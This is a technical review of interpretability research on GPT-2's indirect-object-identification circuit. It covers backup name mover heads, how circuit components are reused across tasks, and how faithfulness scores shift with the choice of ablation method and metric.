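There is strong evidence that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more damage removing each one did once the name movers were gone. A published backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. When they first removed other sets of three heads instead, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance.

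But the list of eight heads published in 2022 may not be the best one. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads in their own ranking at their normal outputs. The drop was 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the 2022 list.

McDougall and colleagues found that backups attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Head 10.7 detects the higher score for "Mary", but most backups must respond to some other part of the name movers' output. They hardly changed when the researchers removed from the backups' input the part that directly raises this score. Nobody has identified what the other part represents.

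Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. This fits their idea that the stream contains a signal that the task is unfinished. But the swap also removes the output of every component between the two groups of heads, so it doesn't isolate that signal.

The influence may be indirect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied heads in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters that retrieve information from earlier text. Removing these heads completely made the backup heads contribute more. Cutting only their direct connections to the backups did not, although copy-suppression heads did respond to this kind of cut. In that model, the retrieval heads seem to influence the backups through other components.

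In GPT-2 small, the only indirect route from heads 9.6 and 9.9 to the backup heads in layer 10 is through the layer 9 MLP, because no other component lies between them at the last token. Cutting the direct connections and the MLP's response separately would show which one the backup heads depend on.

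## The same heads at work on other tasks

Researchers named the 26 heads for what they do in sentences about two people and a gift, but at least one has a wider role. Head 10.7, which lowers the score of "Mary", also suppresses the copying of other words in ordinary text. If the rest of the circuit is equally general, explaining one artificial task could help explain many others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this idea in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found that a model names the colour of an object using mostly the same heads that it uses for IOI.

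Their experiments used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on the colour task. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads across 24 layers, and its head numbers don't correspond to those in GPT-2 small. The results therefore bear on the mechanism described in 2022, but not directly on the 26 heads.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues first had to find the IOI circuit in the larger model, GPT-2 medium. They repeated the path patching procedure on 1,000 prompts. In one, Matthew and Robert have fun at the school, and the prompt ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt.

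The stages are the same as in GPT-2 small. Duplicate token and induction heads detect the second "Robert". Three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and one that the paper gives as both 13.13 and 13.14) pass this information to the end of the sentence. A large group of mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 18.5, then attends to "Matthew" and copies it.

The main difference is negative head 19.1. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers mostly attend to the indirect object and lower its score, which hurts performance on the task. Head 19.1 instead attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the score of "Robert", which improves performance. In path patching, it had the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference. A mostly separate set of heads (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) influences where it attends, which may be how it can attend to one name while the movers attend to the other.

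### Naming the colour of an object

In the Colored Objects task, the model must give the colour of one object from a short list. Merullo and colleagues adapted the task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In one prompt, the list is "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", followed by the question "What color is the pencil?" and then "A:". The model should continue with "Blue". A solved example comes before the list to show that the answer should be a colour.

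On all 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 medium predicted one of the three colours in the list. It picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

On the pencil prompt, the circuit works as follows:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pencil", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, three content gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend mainly to the second "pencil" and the word "color". They pass on which object the question is about.
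3. Mover heads attend to the colours in the list and raise the score of the one they attend to most. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 contribute the most, at 28% and 13% of the logit difference.

The researchers tested the content gatherers by blocking their attention from the end of the prompt to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Blocking the same attention in three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

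| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| Tell the movers where to attend | inhibition heads: avoid "Robert" | content gatherers: find the colour of the pencil |
| Copy the answer | movers copy "Matthew" | mostly the same movers copy "blue" |
| Lower a wrong answer | 19.1 lowers "Robert" | 19.1 has little effect |

In indirect object identification, the model must avoid predicting the repeated name, but in the colour task it must give the colour of the repeated object.

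The inhibition heads are active on the colour task too, but they don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Patching their output improved the logit difference by 1–3%. Head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, a common pattern in inactive heads.

### Counting the overlap

To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads with the largest path patching effects on each task. They judged this to be the smallest share that still included the heads they had identified for both tasks. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, which gives the paper's figure of 78%. The other seven were the three inhibition heads, head 19.1 and the three content gatherers.

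This measure is strict, because heads found in only one circuit lower the score. The 25 shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

The paper presents the number with caution because researchers have no agreed rule for deciding whether a component belongs to a circuit. The count also doesn't reflect differences in importance. For example, head 15.14 matters most for colours, while head 18.5 is much more important for names.

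The 78% figure also depends on the choice of task. Merullo and colleagues knew the Colored Objects task from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to require a strategy similar to the one for indirect object identification, so the figure does not estimate how much two arbitrary tasks have in common.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, GPT-2 Large had five in common and GPT-2 XL had none. But this count can leave out heads that behave similarly on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten IOI heads acted as movers on both tasks and another acted as a negative mover on both, although none of them was in the top ten for colours.

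### Forcing heads to attend to the wrong colours

If the IOI account is right, making the inhibition heads attend only to the wrong colours in the colour task should make the movers attend less to those colours and copy the right one more often. Merullo and colleagues tested this by setting the attention of the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 by hand. On the pencil prompt, each of these heads would put half its attention on "black" and half on "yellow".

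| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| the three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

Forcing the attention of all four heads introduced no new mistakes. However, the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, which makes the gain in accuracy weaker evidence. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the two wrong answers would help almost regardless of how the rest of the model works.

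On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads responded by attending, on average, 8.7% less to the wrong colours and 2.7% more to the right colour. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that had mattered most in the original path patching tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69). One inhibition head, 12.3, also affects the output directly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

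This is good evidence that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names. The evidence would be stronger with a control that forced other heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colours. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 medium normally uses this connection to name colours. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads' signal was too noisy to be useful.

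Merullo and colleagues suggest that the information about which object matters arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. This is plausible because content gatherer head 12.15 is in the same layer as inhibition head 12.3, so 12.3 can't read 12.15's output.

### Tasks with little overlap

A high overlap would mean little if every task used the same heads. Merullo and colleagues contrast their result with the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They report that the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit, though they give no count.

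In GPT-2 medium, the greater-than circuit has 18 components. Three of them, all induction heads, are also in the IOI circuit. MLPs do most of the numerical comparison. The three shared heads make up 17% of the greater-than circuit, but this figure isn't comparable with the 78% overlap, which is a share of all the heads in either circuit. Calculated that way, the overlap between the greater-than and IOI circuits is only about 7%.

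The researchers also studied prompts such as "The capital of France is". Four of the 16 components in the circuit for these prompts are also in the IOI circuit, and all four are mover heads. They attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris", a word that isn't in the prompt. They could still be copying, because earlier work suggests that early MLPs add facts about a country to the model's state at the country's name, so the capital may already be there for the heads to copy.

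Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) tested the published 26 heads more directly in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, which studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Their prompts spread each sequence over several sentences, for example by saying that one person was born in February, the next in March and so on. They kept one circuit running at a time, ablated everything else and measured how much of the full model's logit difference remained. This logit difference is between the next item in the sequence and the last one in the prompt.

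| Circuit kept running | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The three sequence circuits work at least partly on each other's tasks, but the IOI circuit fails on all of them. Its negative scores mean it favoured repeating the last item over continuing the sequence. We would expect this, since the circuit's final step is to copy a word from the prompt and the right answer isn't in the prompt.

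Even so, duplicate token head 0.1 matters for both kinds of task. Removing it from a combined sequence circuit lowered performance by 44% on numerals, 79% on number words and 52% on months. Lan and colleagues think it probably responds to repeated wording in their sentences rather than to the sequences. If so, it does the same job as in the IOI circuit.

### Other jobs in GPT-2 small

The 2022 paper already contained evidence that the name movers do more than move names. It also tested them on the repeated random sequences used to test the induction heads. These sequences have no grammar and no two people to choose between, but most of the name movers, backups and negative heads still affected the score of the next token in the repetition, with the negative heads lowering it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads help predict the next token from context well beyond IOI.

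Experiments on particular prompts can miss such roles, so Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked from the weights alone. They combined a head's value and output matrices with the model's vocabulary to score every pair of words by how strongly the head promotes the second when it attends to the first. A head that copies names gives high scores to pairs such as "Mary" and "Mary", while one that maps countries to capitals gives high scores to pairs such as "France" and "Paris".

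The method recovered all the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. It also found 25 other heads with similar operations that earlier studies had not reported, and another 46 in GPT-2 medium. Some of these may copy only weakly, because Elhelo and Geva's main experiments counted a head as performing an operation if it gave the expected result for 15% of word pairs. The three name movers, by comparison, passed Wang and colleagues' copying test more than 95% of the time.

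Elhelo and Geva also found additional operations in every head the earlier studies had described. This matches an estimate by Kissane and colleagues, who examined the ten sparse autoencoder features most closely linked to each head in GPT-2 small. All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two different roles.

They confirmed this for head 10.2, one of the eight backup name movers, without relying on the autoencoders. The head helps copy digits from earlier in a text, such as the 8 when "Image 5/8" follows "Image 2/8". It also helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. For both tasks, ablating 10.2 did more damage than ablating any other head in layer 10. Copying digits resembles copying names, but completing a web address seems to be a different task.

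A head with several roles can still belong to a fairly specialised group. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that copy names from Pythia 12B, a much larger model, accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%, while average accuracy on other tasks barely changed (90% before and 92% after). They had chosen those other tasks partly because the tasks involved few of the same heads, so the result shows that such a separation is possible but doesn't show that it is typical.

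### Shared heads and shared algorithms

Two circuits can share components without solving their tasks in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises this objection to studies of reuse, including the one by Merullo and colleagues. The paper compares circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

With one automated search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits that the first method found for different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, calculated in the same way as the 78%. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. The search method can therefore affect a circuit's contents more than the task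 does.

This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on overlap alone, but it applies less to Merullo and colleagues, for two reasons. First, much of the overlap in the newer study comes from MLPs, which many tasks may need for general processing. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs, whereas the 78% figure includes only attention heads. Second, Merullo and colleagues redirected heads that are in the IOI circuit but not in the colour circuit, and the shared mover heads responded as predicted. This is better evidence than any overlap count that the movers work the same way on both tasks.

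Low overlap between circuits can be misleading too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that perform a simple copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words generally worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core common to most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

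*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Its searches on different tasks found different sets of heads, but the sets shared a component whose effect carried over between tasks.

Even when two tasks use the same head, its output may differ between them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that this is common but does not measure it. It did find that different prompt styles for the same task shared 73% of the relevant heads on average, and that these shared heads produced the same outputs.

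A head's effect on later components can also change between tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models facts about which of three points had arrows between them. One question was whether a path led from A to C through B, and another was whether an arrow led directly from A to C. The researchers made small changes to one head's output and measured how later components responded.

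In a 1.5-billion-parameter model given the same facts, switching from the path question to the direct-arrow question more than doubled an early head's influence on one later head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238). In two larger models, the researchers edited the internal state so that the model answered a different question from the one in the prompt, and the same heads then responded to different facts. So we can't predict the effect of a head, or even of a connection between heads, on two tasks just from knowing that both tasks use it.

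### A general mechanism or a misleading name

These results may mean that the IOI circuit is an instance of a general mechanism for choosing among candidates in a text. The 2022 work is more valuable because it led to a successful prediction about another task in a larger model. The evidence is strongest for the heads at the two ends of the circuit, which detect repetition and copy the answer. It is weaker for the inhibition step in between, which helped with colours only when the researchers set where the heads attended.

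The mechanism helps when the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt, but not when the model has to compare years or continue a sequence. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, that reuse can occur but that we shouldn't assume it in a new setting.

Another reading is that "name mover" describes these heads only on one set of prompts. There is strong evidence for this, since the corresponding heads in GPT-2 medium copy colours, and most of the name-moving heads in GPT-2 small also act on random tokens. Merullo and colleagues' term, "mover head", is more accurate, though it still doesn't cover everything head 10.2 does. The two readings are compatible because a head can be part of a general copying mechanism and also have unrelated functions, and a name taken from a single task would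 hide both facts.

Neither reading shows that the IOI circuit is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues define completeness by comparing the circuit with the full model on IOI prompts only. Even if head 9.9 also copied colours and digits in other texts, removing it would have the same effect on the Mary and John sentence, and every incompleteness score would stay the same.

Reuse would matter for completeness if it led researchers to heads missing from the circuit. The 25 extra heads that Elhelo and Geva found are candidates, because some of them may copy names on IOI prompts. Their value and output matrices aren't enough to tell whether they do, because those matrices don't determine where a head attends.

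## How the score changes with the ablation and the metric

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% comes from one test. Causal scrubbing, which gave scores of 50% and 22%, differs from that test in several features. Miller and colleagues changed these features separately and found that the same circuit scores near 150% in some versions of the test and below 0% in others.

### Six choices in one test

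An ablation test involves six choices. The right-hand column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they measured faithfulness.

| Choice | Options | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | heads |
| Component | nodes, edges or whole paths | nodes |
| Value | zero, mean, the value on another prompt, noise | mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit specifies | those the circuit specifies |
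| Direction | ablate during a normal prompt, or restore normal values during an altered prompt | ablate |
| Set | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

The last two choices determine what a good circuit should do. If we run the model on an IOI prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, the model should still prefer "Mary". If we ablate the circuit instead, that preference should disappear. We can also run the model on an ABC prompt and restore activations from the IOI prompt, which should bring back the preference for "Mary" if we restore the circuit but not if we restore everything else.

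Restoring the circuit is a more lenient test than ablating the rest of the model, because the parts of the model outside the circuit are still running normally and the restored heads can pass their information on through them.

Miller and colleagues compared seven studies, including the IOI paper, and found that no two matched on all six choices. Faithfulness percentages are therefore hard to compare across papers, even those that use the same metric.

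### The published circuit under other tests

| Change to the 2022 test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the diagram instead of nodes outside the circuit | rises to about 150% |
| Use values from single ABC prompts instead of means | falls |
| Ablate at every token position | falls |
| Use more ABC prompts to compute the means | rises |
| Score BABA and ABBA prompts separately | BABA higher than ABBA |
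| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | rises |

The change from ablating nodes to ablating edges matters most for the published account. The 2022 test keeps connections that the diagram lacks, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. Cutting these connections raises the score, so their net effect must be against "Mary".

One possible cause of the rise in logit difference is the loss of the connection from the name movers to head 10.7. The 2022 diagram omits this connection, but McDougall and colleagues later showed that 10.7 suppresses the name that earlier heads predict. Without the connection, the head would suppress "Mary" less and the logit difference would grow. This is a guess, because Miller and colleagues did not trace the rise to particular connections.

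A faithful circuit should score 100%, so 150% is worse than 87%. The 150% comes from the test that best fits the published hypothesis, which specifies both edges and token positions. The diagram therefore describes the model less well than the list of heads alone does. Causal scrubbing also cuts connections outside the diagram, but it gave scores far below 100%. Unlike the test that gave 150%, it separates whole paths. Variengien's replacement prompts also repeated a name, so they could push the model towards a wrong answer.

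#### How many ABC prompts go into a mean

In their companion post, Miller and colleagues report that averaging over about four ABC prompts reproduces the 87% figure, and that larger samples give higher scores. They suspect an oversight in the code. The public version divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, so each mean uses far fewer prompts than requested. According to the paper, the original means used around seven prompts per template, roughly what 100 prompts spread over 15 templates would give.

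The earlier split of a head's output into an average μ and a prompt-specific part δ shows why this matters. A mean over n prompts is

μ + [δ(x₁) + δ(x₂) + ... + δ(xₙ)] / n.

A mean over n = 1 prompt is the same as resample ablation. With more prompts, the parts specific to each prompt increasingly cancel. If the prompts are independent, the typical size of what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to half its single-prompt size at four prompts and a tenth at 100. A mean over four prompts therefore still contains considerable information about particular wrong names. Miller and colleagues think this information pushes the model towards those names, which would explain why small samples and single prompts both lower the score.

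Estimating the mean from the small sample made the circuit look less faithful than a better estimate would have. The effect of resampling was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes (p = 10⁻⁵) but not when they ablated edges.

#### Differences between prompts

The gap between BABA and ABBA prompts may not be specific to the 26 heads. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find a separate IOI circuit in GPT-2 for each name order. The circuit found on ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA. The circuit found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. Both circuits did better on BABA prompts, although all four scores are so low that neither circuit explains much.

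Scores vary far more between individual prompts than between the two name orders. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some scores exceeded 10,000%. Few were close to 100%, although the average looked reasonable.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's logit difference over all prompts, averaged the model's, and divided one by the other. Miller and colleagues also divided first, on each prompt, and then averaged the percentages. The results can differ a lot, as in this invented example:

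| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 400% |
| Average | 2.25 | 3 | 250% |

The ratio of the averages is 3 / 2.25, or 133%, while the average of the ratios is 250%. The ratio of the averages weights each prompt by the model's own logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The average of the ratios weights both prompts equally, even though the model has only a slight preference on prompt 2.

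Miller and colleagues call the average of ratios a more natural metric than the ratio of averages. A peer reviewer of the IOI paper had raised the difference between the two, and Miller and colleagues use a counterexample to show that Wang and colleagues' reply was mistaken. In the counterexample, the model's logit difference is always 1 or −1 and averages almost zero, while the circuit's is always 1. The ratio of averages is then very large, but the average of ratios lies between −1 and 1.

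That example shows that the two formulas are not equivalent, but the 2022 formula seems better than the average of ratios for summarising the average effect on IOI. GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on the task is 3.56, well above zero, but on single prompts it is sometimes close to zero. If the model gives 0.01 and the circuit gives 1.01, they differ by only 1 but the ratio is 10,100%. Some of the most extreme outliers probably arise this way. Ratios are also hard to interpret when the model is wrong. If the model gives −0.5 and the circuit gives 2, the ratio is −400%, which could cancel out a ratio of 400% on another prompt.

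### Errors that cancel

Neither formula reliably detects disagreement on single prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt, while the circuit gives 6 on half of them and 2 on the rest. The circuit's average is 4, so the ratio of averages is 100%. The average of ratios is also 100%, halfway between 150% and 50%. But the mean absolute error,

E[ |circuit's logit difference − model's logit difference| ],

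is 2, because the circuit misses by 2 every time.

The real model's logit difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If its distribution is roughly bell-shaped, guessing the mean of 3.56 on every prompt would give a mean absolute error of about 1.1. A circuit with an error of 2 would therefore predict the logit difference on individual prompts less accurately than that constant guess.

The critical reviewer had raised this objection to the average. Lawrence Chan later agreed that the circuit was probably overfitted to the mean logit difference and wrote, without giving a figure, that it does not hold up well under the mean absolute difference.

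Chan nevertheless considers the average the right metric here because Wang and colleagues defined the task by it. Chan also repeats the argument about noise from Redwood Research's work on causal scrubbing. An appendix to that work gives an extreme case. If an explanation had to match a model's full range of outputs, we would have to explain the outputs of a randomly initialised network, even though it does nothing interesting. However, a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* proposes averaging absolute differences instead and describes that part of the appendix as controversial even among its authors.

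The defence is strongest if the variation between prompts is noise. But GPT-2 small gives the same logits every time it runs on the same prompt, so the variation comes from how the model processes different names, objects and templates. Some of it may only reflect quirks of particular names, but an account of the mechanism should at least explain the larger, repeatable differences. The 87% score is no evidence that the circuit explains them. Chan accepts a version of this point, that explaining a model's successes is not enough for someone who wants to understand its failures.

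### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2 small independently of these tests, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program specifies exactly how the resulting model works.

One Tracr model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Its circuit contains the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output. The head reads from the MLP and directly from the input, but it uses only the position of each letter from the direct connection.

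Whether that direct connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another string. The third letter is still in third position, so the head loses nothing it needs, and the connection can be left out.
- Zero ablation removes the position information. The model then fails, so the circuit has to include the connection.

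Conmy and colleagues had used this model and another Tracr model to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and they failed to recover the whole key. Miller and colleagues drew up a new key for resample ablation and changed two of the algorithms so that they ablated edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the correct circuits perfectly. The third algorithm, ACDC, provides the cleanest evidence because it already ablated edges, so only its answer key changed.

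Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has a correct circuit only once we specify the ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. They give the example of IOI, where zero ablation requires the circuit to determine that a name comes next but mean ablation does not.

The information in the replacement value matters more here than the kind of ablation. A reader of the companion post pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would also remove the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues agreed that their contrast between zero and mean ablation had been imprecise. The term "mean ablation" therefore does not specify a test unless we also know which prompts the mean was taken over.

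### Which choices are free

The Tracr result doesn't make every difference between scores a difference between tasks. A mean over four ABC prompts and a mean over 100 are estimates of the same quantity, and the larger sample is simply a better estimate. For the IOI circuit, the published hypothesis settles several of the other choices:

| Choice | What the hypothesis implies |
|---|---|
| Nodes or edges | edges, because the diagram specifies connections |
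| Token positions | the specified ones, because the circuit includes each head only at certain tokens |
| Circuit or everything else | everything else, to test whether the circuit is enough; the circuit, to test whether the model needs it |
| Replacement prompts | ABC prompts, to remove the repeated name but keep the sentence |
| Mean or resampled values | neither |
| Average or absolute error | absolute error, if the claim covers individual prompts |

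Miller and colleagues agree that a circuit defined by edges and positions needs a test that uses both. They find no clearly correct answer for some other choices, such as whether to ablate with mean or resampled values. The reader who raised the point about web text thought that a sufficiently clear question always determines which ablation to use.

The choices left to the experimenter can't fully explain this circuit's problem. The settled choices lead to testing edges at specified positions, and the median score on that test is well above 100%. Miller and colleagues also found no significant difference between mean and resampled values at that level of testing. Wang and colleagues could reasonably have reported a score for their list of heads, but their diagram makes a stronger claim and fails this edge test, which is the best fit for that claim.

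### Mean, resampled or optimal values

Redwood Research's case for resampling includes a toy model with three parts. The model normally uses parts 1 and 2 together, but because it was trained with dropout, it uses part 3 when part 2 is missing. If we replace part 2's output with zero or its mean, part 3 compensates and part 2 looks useless. If we replace it with part 2's output on another prompt, part 2 doesn't appear to be missing, so part 3 stays inactive and performance drops. Resampling would then reveal that the model depends on part 2, which part 3 otherwise hides, much as the backup name movers hide the role of the name movers.

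But resampling can also push a model's accuracy below chance. Miller and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on a task where it predicts which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all activations with means, accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because the model now gave that athlete's sport instead. A low score under resampling can therefore result from misleading replacement activations, even if the circuit works.

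Let f(x, y) be the model's output when the circuit receives prompt x and everything else receives values y. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), while resampling computes f(x, y) for one random y. A commenter on the companion post argued that both approximate E[f(x, y)], the average output over all possible replacements, with little computation. They can give different results because a transformer's output for an average input is generally not the average of its outputs.

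#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson take the opposite view from Redwood Research and try to remove as much of the misleading effect as possible. For a component A, their optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = argminₐ E[ D(M(X), Mₐ(X)) ],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction, Mₐ(X) is its prediction with A fixed at a, and D measures how far apart the two predictions are. They find a* by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage.

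Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the single value that does the least damage on average. Random replacements unrelated to the prompt can't do less, because their expected damage is an average over values that each do at least that much. On the IOI task, optimal ablation's ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from a more careful method, which takes each replacement from a matching prompt with random names. The correlation was 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

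The choice of ablation changes how the 2022 circuit compares with other circuits. With mean ablation, resampling or matched prompts, automatic searches found circuits that had fewer edges and did 84–85% less damage than the 2022 circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Li and Janson describe the 2022 circuit as approximately optimal for its size under optimal ablation.

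They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, reasoning that a circuit based on such careful study probably contains the important parts. That is a reasonable argument for the method, but it means we can't also use the result as independent evidence for the circuit. Optimal ablation also favors the circuit by design, because it fits the replacement constants to make the remaining parts work as well as possible. The constants can supply any information that IOI prompts have in common, though not whether the answer to a particular prompt is "Mary" or "John".

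Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat the 84–85% as proof that Wang and colleagues chose the wrong heads. Much of that gap could come from how the circuit reacts to misleading replacement values. Li and Janson's damage measure also covers the model's predictions for every word, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to explain only the choice between two names.

### How the metric affects which heads we find

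The choice of metric also matters when researchers are still searching for a circuit. Zhang and Nanda tested how well different metrics recover the known IOI heads. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer, and restored one head's output at a time from the original prompt. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

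Researchers who used probability as the metric missed negative name mover 11.10. The altered prompt had already lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and 11.10 scored −0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and with it the researchers found both negative heads. When they used ABC prompts, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither negative head with the probability metric.

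Even with the logit difference, a good metric, the researchers found only one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John". When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three in almost every version of the test. Zhang and Nanda suggest that each change traces different information through the model, and recommend trying several.

The researchers also tested Gaussian noise, which corrupts a prompt by adding random numbers to a word's embedding instead of changing the word. At the end of a normal IOI prompt, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With noise on the second "John", they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the researchers replaced the name instead. The noise seems to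 have both removed the information about John and disrupted the name movers. It also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head, look harmful.

### Attempts at a standard

One response to this sensitivity is to fix the test in advance. The 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues gives every prompt a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement activations, because the partner largely defines the task. If the partner replaces one name with a random name, for example, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. The benchmark also changes the formula:

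faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. With replacement values that favour neither name, m(∅) is about zero and this is the 2022 formula. With partner prompts that favour the other name, the two formulas disagree. If the model scores 4, the fully ablated model −4 and the circuit 2, the new formula gives 75% and the old one gives 50%.

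Mueller and colleagues also separate two aims that researchers often combine under "faithfulness". The first is to find parts that help the model do the task, and the second is to find every part that matters, including those that hurt performance. They measure faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot it against size. The area under the curve measures success at the first aim, and the area between the curve and a line at 100% measures failure at the second. A circuit with 150% faithfulness would do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

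A benchmark that evaluates every circuit with the same ablation favors search methods that use a similar one. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one search method had an average distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.03 when it used the benchmark's partner prompts, 0.28 with mean ablation and 0.29 with a simplified form of optimal ablation. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the partner prompts to do best because they also used them to evaluate every circuit. The benchmark makes search methods comparable, but it doesn't show whether its ablation is the right one for a given question.

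Wang and colleagues' definitions of completeness and minimality also have problems. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. Suppose a model adds the outputs of three parts, A, B and C, which contribute 3, 1 and −1, for a total of 3. A circuit with A and B scores 4 and is incomplete. If we drop B, the circuit scores 3, like the model. If we then remove A from both the circuit and the model, each scores 0. The smaller circuit fully passes the completeness test, although it leaves out B and C, which both affect the model's output.

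More recent papers often use "completeness" for a simpler test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a circuit is complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating the whole model. Bayat Makou and colleagues check that accuracy falls close to zero without the circuit. Either test would expose a circuit that misses an entire backup route, but each removes components only once. The 2022 definition covers every subset of the circuit, which is how Wang and colleagues found the large gaps in their own circuit.

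Researchers still used different ablations and metrics in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses mean ablation and a ratio of averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues use resampling, measure the change in the model's whole prediction, and compare each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* keeps its sets of heads fixed and reports how their effects change under three interventions, without assuming that one circuit is right for all three.

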